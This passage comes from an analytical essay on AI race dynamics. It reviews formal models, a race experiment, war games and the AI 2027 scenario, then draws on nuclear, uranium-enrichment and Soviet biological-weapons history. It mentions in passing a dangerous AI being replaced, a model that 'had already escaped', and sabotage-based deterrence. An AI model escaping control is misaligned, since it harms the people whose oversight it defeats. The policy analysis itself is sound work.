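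Lowering enmity might be easier than merging teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge that the winner will give a share τ of its profits to good causes. Teams then have less to lose if a rival wins, so they behave as if enmity were lower. They may value those causes less than their own profits, and e_wc, the enmity towards the donations, measures how much less. The pledge multiplies the original enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ × e_wc). If the winner gives away half its profits and e_wc is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to about 0.63, and the four-team risk in the worked example falls from 0.80 to 0.68.

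In Bova and colleagues' design, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up profits that its rivals keep. They acknowledge that a firm that had just won the race might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. A designated leader's promise to share its gains would have the same weakness.

### When rivals can respond

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and never react to one another. Real labs compete for years, and each can speed up or slow down in response to the others. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Their paper appeared in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up.

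In the model, each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from a complete pause to top speed. Safety research advances on its own at a fixed fraction g of top speed. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm has gone beyond the level that safety research has reached, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

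Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms race at top speed forever. In the other, which they call pacing, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research slows or stops until its rival catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety research does. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing causes a disaster.

When both firms slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, both prefer to race, so a safe pace can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it also loses ground. If the hazard is higher than this second figure, racing can't last, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. If the hazard is between the two figures, both patterns are stable, and each firm will race or keep a safe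 pace depending on which it expects the other to do.

One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, near the top of the range between them. A leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away. This small difference is enough to keep a purely selfish firm racing. Both firms would do better if they could count on each other to slow down.

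This makes coordination look more promising than it does in Armstrong's model. Two firms can hold each other to a safe pace simply because each knows that cheating would restart the race. Faster safety research and more patient firms make this easier. But if capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader prefers to keep racing because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long. An agreement that might work today could therefore be impossible after a few more years of racing.

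A single project would have no rival to hold it to a safe pace. Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse a lone firm, but their profit formula allows a rough calculation. Suppose the rival has stopped for good, α and g are unchanged, the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, as in the example. Relative to its initial profits, the remaining firm's future profits are worth 1/(3 − 1) = 0.50 if it keeps to the pace of safety research and 1/(3 + 0.9 − 2), or about 0.53, if it races. So it races, even though two firms facing the same hazard could have kept each other slow. The lone firm has more reason to speed up because no rival's progress cancels part of its gain.

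The calculation assumes that profits keep growing exponentially with capability and that the firm ignores any harm to the public. A public project might care about neither profit nor speed. Still, the example shows that removing rivals doesn't automatically make r zero. The lone team in Armstrong's model is safe because it gains nothing by hurrying. A real leader could gain from hurrying, so it would be safe only if its owners were patient or somebody made it slow down.

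### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm can hide its newest models for a period L before releasing them. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can notice. If safety research moves at half of top speed, a six-month delay gives that firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In most of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Pacing fails at any delay when the hazard is low, and survives any delay when the hazard is high enough. Outside evaluators who work inside a lab and report on its unreleased models would in effect shorten the delay.

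Transparency helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while in Armstrong's it usually hurts. Armstrong's teams are already racing and have no way to reach an agreement, so they learn only how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use what they learn to punish cheating. Information about capabilities is therefore useful if the labs have an agreement to enforce, but may be harmful if they only use it to compare themselves with each other. A proposal to designate a leader would need to secure the commitment to stand down before disclosing who is ahead, or at the same time.

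### When the competitors are states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether two self-interested states might both decide to pause work on superintelligence. Two of the paper's seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

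Each state chooses either to race or to pause. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to its rival, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. This is an important difference from Armstrong's model, in which a rival's victory at full enmity is as bad as a disaster. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are very uncertain.

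Four situations can arise, depending on how bad a catastrophe looks (C) and how far ahead one state is. If catastrophe looks mild enough, both states race. If it looks terrible enough, both pause whatever the other does. In between, the states may face a problem of trust, where each will pause if it believes the other will, or the leading state may pause while the weaker one races to catch up.

In their formulas, a joint pause is stable if C is at least 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state would pause whatever its rival did only if C were at least about 8.9. Both figures assume that the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and capability strongly affects who wins (a σ of 0.1 in their notation). Most people who think superintelligence could cause human extinction would put C far above either number, but it isn't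 clear that governments would. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These show that concern has spread, but a government can set up a safety institute and still decide to race.

The effect of a lead is the most relevant part of the model for the single-project proposal. Let C be 2, so that two evenly matched states could sustain a joint pause. Now suppose one of them gets far enough ahead to win 90% of the time if both make the same choice. The leader will now pause even if its rival races. But the weaker state will race unless C is at least 3.7, because it would probably lose if both paused. Racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 5%, which is much lower than the 15% risk when both race but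 higher than the risk under the joint pause that was possible when they were level. An American project that merged its labs to get further ahead of China might have this effect.

The word "pause" is somewhat misleading because a state that pauses in this model can still win. It is choosing slow and careful development over fast and risky development. The results therefore offer little evidence about a true ban, under which nobody builds superintelligence. The model also ends when one state succeeds, so it leaves out the danger that the loser will finish its own system later. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with allowing each state only one move.

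### People playing a race

All of these models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers gradually copy whoever is doing better. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. In a short race for a large prize, unsafe behaviour is better for the group as a whole if the risk of a setback is below 1 − 1/s. Safe behaviour reliably spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues think regulation would clearly help only in this range.

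Han later worked on an experiment in which people played a similar race for money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had online participants take the role of companies competing for technological supremacy. The researchers recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose to develop safely, which moved them forward one step, or unsafely, which moved them 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share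 of rounds in which they had chosen unsafely, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

People chose unsafely 56% of the time both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safely can expect 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafely can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, but 27 if it is 60% and only 7 if it is 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added after the first results failed to match their model, people chose unsafely 64% of the time. The researchers had also expected a person's general attitude to risk to matter, but found no sign that it did.

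The clearest other pattern in the data was that players copied their opponents. If the opponent had just chosen unsafely, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round more than doubled. Players who began unsafely also tended to keep choosing unsafely, though this was only borderline significant once the analysis accounted for the other patterns.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. But this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen unsafely, the effect disappeared or reversed. A simpler analysis, which ignores players' last choices when estimating the effect of position, gives a weak effect in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos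 and Han say these analyses were exploratory and don't establish causes.

The experiment also can't show that competition makes people unsafe, since every participant had a rival. Some may have chosen unsafely because it paid more in each round. Unsafe players didn't put anyone else at risk, and losing a £2 prize is a poor proxy for a catastrophe. The participants weren't lab executives, who would have advisers and months to decide.

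Still, the copying result is consistent with the worry about failed attempts. If one lab's risky move makes its rivals more likely to take risks, a lab that rushes to become the leader could make the whole field less careful, even if it fails. Copying might also spread caution, because players were more likely to be safe when their opponents had just been safe.

### War games and scenarios

War games let players invent their own moves, including bargains and betrayals that a researcher might not think to include in a model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players explore possible futures for AI, over four years. It reports that races between players were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe,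 and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments.

The conflict between companies and governments is the most useful of these findings here because the formal models omit it. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as one decision-maker, and Armstrong and colleagues do the same with each team. A national project would contain a government, the companies it had merged and researchers who used to compete with each other. If these groups pursue different goals, the project may be unable to slow down even when its leaders want to.

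The games can't show how likely any of this is. Their designers decide in advance how AI can progress and what it can do, so a game will tend to show that races are dangerous if its designers built in that assumption. Players don't lose real companies or wars when they make mistakes. The findings also rest on what facilitators noticed, which can reveal problems but is a poor measure of how often they occur. The research organisation RAND has run its own exercises, called the Day After AGI, in which players act as senior American officials in a crisis. Exercises like these are better at revealing which decisions officials are unprepared for than at predicting how a foreign government would respond.

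Written scenarios give their authors even more control. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the one where humanity avoids disaster, the American government transfers much of the computing power of other American AI companies to the leading one. The larger lead gives that company time to replace a dangerous AI with a safer one. This shows how a merger could help in a specific and fairly plausible chain of events. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues decided that the companies would give up their chips, that the merger would go smoothly and that the leader would use the extra time well. Each of those steps could fail, and neither a scenario nor a game can show how often they would. The history of nuclear weapons, where governments actually tried to stop others from catching up, is better evidence of how rivals react.

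## Nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. In those four years it stopped sharing its methods with its closest ally, secretly tried to gain control of the world's best uranium, and offered to put the technology under an international authority if the Soviet Union accepted American terms. The monopoly still ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Historians know much more about the American decisions than the Soviet ones, so this period is better evidence of how a leader behaves than of what its main rival was thinking.

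### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for people who want a national AI project. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that Britain started the earliest concerted effort to build a bomb, and that the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union followed. But Britain needed its money and materials for the rest of the war effort, so it paused its own work and sent its experts to America, where they became junior partners. The western Allies ended up with one project because they had a common enemy and only one of them could easily afford it. They also had no rival companies to merge, since governments paid for the work and were the only customers.

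Fear of a German bomb made the project urgent. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the next year Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that fission might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The fear was reasonable but mistaken, because the German programme never got far. By late 1944, Allied investigators following the armies into Europe had found documents that showed this. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb two months later.

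By then the bomb had other uses. The United States was still fighting Japan, and some officials expected the bomb to help them negotiate with the Soviet Union. The project had also spent a great deal of public money in secret, and its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted to justify the expense. Rotblat later wrote that his colleagues most often said they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work.

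A government that launched an AI project to beat a rival could also overestimate that rival. The wartime case suggests that the government might continue the project even after discovering its mistake, because the project would by then have a budget, a staff and other purposes. A peacetime government might find it easier to stop, because it would have no second enemy to fight.

### Britain loses its place

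The partnership with Britain didn't last long after the war. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned the sharing of nuclear information even with close allies. An early draft had allowed some scientific exchange. As Andrew Brown explains, by the time President Truman signed the Act, passing on "restricted data" could carry the death penalty, and the term covered civilian as well as military information. The Americans believed the Act overrode their wartime agreements with Britain.

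*What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, describes American worries that a nuclear plant in Britain would be insecure. A spy scandal in Canada had just exposed a British scientist as a Soviet agent. The Americans also knew that British scientists were returning home from the Manhattan Project, which made Britain the next country most likely to build a bomb, and they saw no reason to help it do so.

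On 8 January 1947, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and a small group of ministers decided that Britain would develop its own atomic weapons. The country could barely afford it, and the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952.

The Act shut Britain out, but it was only part of the reason Britain went from being the leader's partner to its competitor. Brown notes that Britain began contingency plans for producing plutonium, a bomb material, in September 1945, almost a year before the Act. That November, Winston Churchill told Parliament he assumed Britain had already agreed to make bombs, and nobody objected.

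Britain might have accepted a share in an American programme instead, since Attlee kept trying to revive the collaboration. A British Academy account of the reasons British governments gave over the years for having nuclear weapons lists influence in Washington, a place in arms-control talks and a contribution to western defence. It finds that they hardly ever argued that a great nation should trust nobody else with its survival. In 1947, though, Britain had no formal American promise of protection, and NATO, the western military alliance, was still two years away. The Act probably didn't give Britain the ambition to have a bomb, but it removed the main alternative to building one alone.

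Britain's experience is a warning to any AI lab thinking of stopping its own work to help a rival. Britain paused its nuclear weapons programme and contributed its best people to the American one, but Congress then refused to honour what the US president had agreed. The people who promise a follower a share of the benefits may not be in charge when those benefits are due. Britain got more by competing. The United States resumed sharing weapons information in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

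### Four years ahead of the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. One American war plan had assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, officials thought that Soviet industry was too backward and its uranium too poor. Groves compared Soviet industry to an ox-cart and American industry to an automobile. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had made a much better forecast in September 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that nobody could monopolise the raw materials.

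Spies helped the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, who had come to the Manhattan Project with the British scientists, passed on information about it, and Stalin decided to copy the American methods. The Americans also gave some help by accident. In August 1945 they published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, which Groves believed would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. When Groves cut a passage about an unexpected problem in the plutonium reactors from the second edition, Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the change. The historian David Holloway has estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the lead by two or three years.

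The philosopher Toby Ord draws on this history to argue that an AI project with security as tight as that at Los Alamos would still leak key ideas, leaving rivals close behind, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. He therefore rejects plans that delay AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives.

The United States expanded its nuclear arsenal while it was ahead, which counts against the idea that a leader far enough ahead will slow down. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949, and it continued its weapons programme while its diplomats discussed international control. Zaidi and Dafoe find that officials were so confident of staying ahead that they worried too little about an arms race. Many even opposed building a system to detect Soviet tests. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb, the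 United States responded by developing the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952.

A supporter of a single AI project could reply that the bomb's makers wanted a weapon, whereas an AI project could make safety its purpose. But the people running the AI project would face the same temptation to treat their lead as permanent.

The monopoly also didn't give the United States a practical way to stop its rival. Several generals and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed threatening Soviet nuclear facilities with atomic attack unless Moscow accepted international control. But the United States had few bombs and didn't know where many of its targets were. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response, and the American public was tired of war.

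Barnett and Scher argue that a national AI project would need an advantage large enough to shut down projects abroad. Even when the United States had the only atomic bombs, it judged that shutting down foreign bomb projects would require too great a sacrifice or was unnecessary. Superintelligence might give its owner more options than a few dozen bombs did, but a government that planned to rely on those options would be guessing.

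### The plan for a world authority

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed taking every dangerous nuclear activity, meaning any with a military use, away from individual countries and placing it under an international monopoly. A group of consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, worked out the details. They assumed that inspections alone would fail, because a country with its own mines and plants could secretly divert material to weapons.

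A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would do this work instead. As the text in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains, it would own the world's useful uranium and thorium, or control them through leases, and keep surveying for new deposits. It would also run the production plants and carry out all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could still do other research and build relatively safe power reactors under its licences, using fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for bombs. (The consultants thought this treatment was possible, but it isn't.)

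The design made cheating easier to identify. Because only the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have them all. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposed AI monopoly, MAGIC, resembles this plan, with large training runs in place of bomb production and chips in place of uranium.

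The transition was harder to design. The United States would hand over information, facilities and finally its bombs in stages. Oppenheimer (1946), in *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, acknowledges that knowledge was part of the American monopoly and that sharing it could speed up a rival. The plan protected the United States from this danger by leaving the bombs until last, and it set no date for ending their production. The Soviet Union would therefore have to open itself to international control while the United States remained armed.

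Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch told the delegates in June 1946 that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had changed the plan in ways that made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept.

Baruch wanted violators to face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to block it by using its Security Council veto. His plan returned mining and refining to private companies, which weakened the authority's control over raw materials. He also insisted that the first step be a survey of Soviet uranium resources. The United States could then have learned what the Soviets had and abandoned the agreement before giving up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary,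 complained that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, before deciding whether to keep playing.

The argument over the formal veto was probably a waste of time. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond with force whatever the Security Council decided, as Wallace and Acheson both pointed out. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

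Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators. The United States would have had to disarm first, with no reliable way to check that the Soviet Union wasn't building bombs. In December the American plan won ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet cooperation.

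The RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If they are right, a fairer proposal might have done better. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better policymaking, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. After Hiroshima, Stalin had also committed himself to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

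Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet Union, so their account of Stalin's intentions is less certain than their account of American policy. The two explanations are compatible, since Baruch's terms gave the Soviets good reasons to refuse, and Stalin would probably have refused better terms too. Signore Galilei's essay *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

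Compared with never having tried, the failed talks probably made little difference to the Soviet programme, which was already under way and continued throughout. Both governments were by then using the negotiations for propaganda, which can't have improved relations. The failure mattered more to Britain, whose ministers approved their own bomb when they saw no prospect of an international agreement. An AI treaty that the leading country wrote to suit itself would face similar suspicion, especially if rivals had to reveal their chips and models before the leader gave anything up.

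### From American fuel to a Pakistani bomb

The United States also lost its advantage in nuclear fuel. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with a few per cent uranium-235, and bombs usually need far more. Raising the proportion is called enrichment, and the same equipment can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

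The Manhattan Project considered enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin it at high speed to separate the heavier atoms from the lighter ones. Groves stopped this work because the machines kept breaking down, and put the money into gaseous diffusion, a more certain but very expensive method. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, describes how German and Austrian prisoners then helped the Soviet Union develop a simple, reliable centrifuge. One of the prisoners, Gernot Zippe, later described it to the Americans and rebuilt it at the University of Virginia.

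West German and Dutch researchers were openly developing centrifuges to fuel their own reactors and eventually stop depending on American supplies. American officials were alarmed that the technology might be easy to hide. In 1960 a contractor, Union Carbide, estimated that an advanced industrial country could produce bomb material with centrifuges in about five years, and a non-industrial one in about eight with foreign help. A small plant would fit in a modest building and use around four megawatts, compared with hundreds or thousands for gaseous diffusion. America's huge diffusion plants gave it little protection against countries that could use a cheaper method.

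The United States tried to keep the centrifuge from spreading. It opposed Brazil's attempt to buy West German machines in 1954, though Brazil later obtained some, according to William Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*. In 1960 it reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep the technology secret. John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, knew that secrecy might fail but thought it "worth trying", according to Burr's *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*. The three European countries went on to develop centrifuges together. In March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo (UK Government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971), which led to the enrichment company Urenco. Until then, enrichment had been mainly an American and Soviet monopoly, according to *URENCO 1970‒2020*, a brochure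 from the anti-nuclear group Laka.

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory that worked for Urenco. A Carnegie Endowment timeline (2005) records that he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file, adds that he later spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge. He took documents home to work on and asked colleagues to photograph drawings. FDO moved him off the project in 1975, and he returned to Pakistan that year. Pakistan used what he took to build a secret enrichment plant, and his network later passed centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that the technology apparently reached Libya too.

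The wish to stop relying on American nuclear fuel motivated the German and Dutch work on centrifuges, the technology that Khan stole. But centrifuges were also expected to make fuel cheaper, and West Germany already had what American officials considered the world's most advanced centrifuge programme in 1960. The Europeans might well have built centrifuges even if American supplies had been completely dependable, so it is hard to blame the whole chain on American control of fuel.

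The link from Urenco to the theft is weaker. The three partners were supposed to approve any foreigner who worked on sensitive material, but nobody asked them about Khan. Nonproarchive blames Dutch security, noting that the clearance system checked whether people could keep secrets but not whether they should have access to technology that could spread nuclear weapons. The United States had pressed for more secrecy, so the theft happened partly because its partners carried out that American policy badly.

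Pakistan also had its own reason to want a bomb. Its rival India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Pakistan then stepped up its efforts, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. No American fuel policy would have removed that motive. Without Khan's help, Pakistan might have taken longer or relied on plutonium, but it would probably still have tried to build a bomb.

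American policy after the theft is easier to criticise. The National Security Archive describes the effort to stop Pakistan as half-hearted because the United States had other Cold War priorities. A more serious allegation comes from Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister. He told a radio station in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. The claim rests on his memory of events thirty years earlier, and other evidence suggests confusion. In the Carnegie timeline, Dutch intelligence was watching Khan soon after he started work, but according to the British file there were no grounds for suspicion before 1975. Britain learned of the breach only after about four years, according to an MP's question in Hansard (1980).

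On balance, American control of fuel was one cause of Urenco and a minor cause of Pakistan's bomb. The episode still shows how a monopoly can weaken itself. Customers who depend on a single supplier have reason to develop their own source, and the technology can leak from each new source, even if the supplier is friendly.

### The settlement that held

President Eisenhower told the United Nations in December 1953 that the atomic monopoly was over, according to The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025). In 1957, governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear facilities. It is much weaker than the authority Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted, because it doesn't own the world's uranium and countries keep their own plants.

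The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and allow the IAEA to check that they aren't diverting civilian material. In return, the treaty protects their right to nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The bargain is unequal, but it gave most countries something they wanted, along with assurance that their neighbours would face the same inspections.

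Alliances gave some of them another reason to sign. West Germany and Japan had the industry and scientists to build bombs, but the United States had promised to defend them. Britain's decision in 1947 to build a bomb suggests that such promises matter, since its ministers believed that only a British bomb could guarantee protection. But guarantees didn't satisfy every ally. Britain completed its bomb after joining NATO, and France tested its first in 1960 as a member.

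President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is not the only reason the number is so low, because many countries never wanted a bomb. Still, the settlement has lasted more than half a century, which makes it far more successful than any attempt at a monopoly.

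Boudreaux and his colleagues think the nuclear settlement became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The settlement didn't end the competition between them, and by 1959 the number of nuclear weapons had already passed 10,000. It is therefore better evidence for limiting the number of developers than for relying on several competitors to behave safely. A critic of a single AI project can point out that five powers kept one another in check, and a supporter can reply that they did so by threatening to kill hundreds of millions of people.

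### What carries over to AI

Historians warn against drawing simple lessons from this record. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* disputes the familiar story that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the early nuclear years are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the result. Hatz argues that a failed policy can still be a useful warning even if the technologies differ. It can show which problems to look for, but not how often they will occur.

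The most obvious difference is that a country with a stolen bomb design still has to produce the nuclear material, while a thief who copies model weights needs only enough chips to run them. After Khan returned home, Pakistan had to buy thousands of steel tubes and other specialised equipment, then build and run a plant. This took years, and foreign governments could notice the work.

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. Hatz notes that they are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. But Mauricio Baker, in a study Hatz reviews, thinks inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as past nuclear treaties if they concentrated on chips and developed the right methods in time. An international monopoly would therefore have a better chance of preventing rivals from training new models than of recovering a model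 that had already escaped.

AI also differs from early nuclear technology in its commercial demand. States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, when its economic value was uncertain, whereas private companies lead AI development and already sell their products around the world. In this respect AI is more like enrichment than the bomb. West Germany and the Netherlands were American allies, but they still wanted their own fuel supply. Countries that depended on one American AI project might likewise want their own AI, and their companies could pay for some of the work by selling to other customers with the same worry. A project that guaranteed access on good terms might reduce demand for alternatives, but Britain's experience after 1945 would give allies reason to doubt the guarantee.

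The nuclear settlement also depended on the fact that once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If there isn't one, a treaty recognising a few AI powers might limit their number but leave each with a strong reason to race. Some researchers hope that threats of sabotage could create a balance like the nuclear one. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, each country holds back because it expects the others to disable any AI project that seems close to dominance.

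That would require countries to know how far their rivals had got. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples in the weeks after the first Soviet test, from which Washington learned that its monopoly was over. But nuclear tests revealed a programme only once it had succeeded. Before that, American officials had to guess, and they overestimated Germany's progress and underestimated the Soviet Union's. An AI developer might not reveal even that much, because it can reach a dangerous level of capability inside an ordinary data centre without announcing it.

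## Biological weapons, satellites, rockets and the genome

A country can hide a biological weapons programme even more easily than a nuclear one, because the laboratories and fermenters that make vaccines can also make weapons. When governments banned biological weapons in 1972, they had no way to check that everyone had stopped, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme.

Other attempts to keep a technology under one organisation's control had different problems. The members of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, accepted limits on competing systems, but its American founders eventually allowed rivals. Europe built its own rocket partly because the United States set conditions on launching European satellites. A private company set out to beat the Human Genome Project even though the project was public, open and widely supported.

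### A ban that nobody could check

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years and converted the facilities to other uses. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that Britain, which had also given up its weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

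The Soviet leadership had already decided to break it. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's existing programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret edict from that year ordering the creation of Biopreparat, which looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry but answered to the Ministry of Defence. Its scientists used genetic engineering, then new, to try to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. The whole programme, including the laboratories of three ministries, grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

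The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, signed it, and violated it for as long as the country existed. Its biological weapons programme came to light after the director of one of the programme's institutes defected to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed.

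Russia's first president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992 and promised to abolish the programme, but he left its military managers in their jobs. Russia also agreed that year to open its military laboratories to foreign visitors, then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main laboratories were still closed to foreign visitors.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

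If Soviet leaders expanded the programme because they thought the Americans were cheating, inspections might have reassured them. If they wanted an advantage over countries that had disarmed, inspections could only have caught them or kept them from signing.

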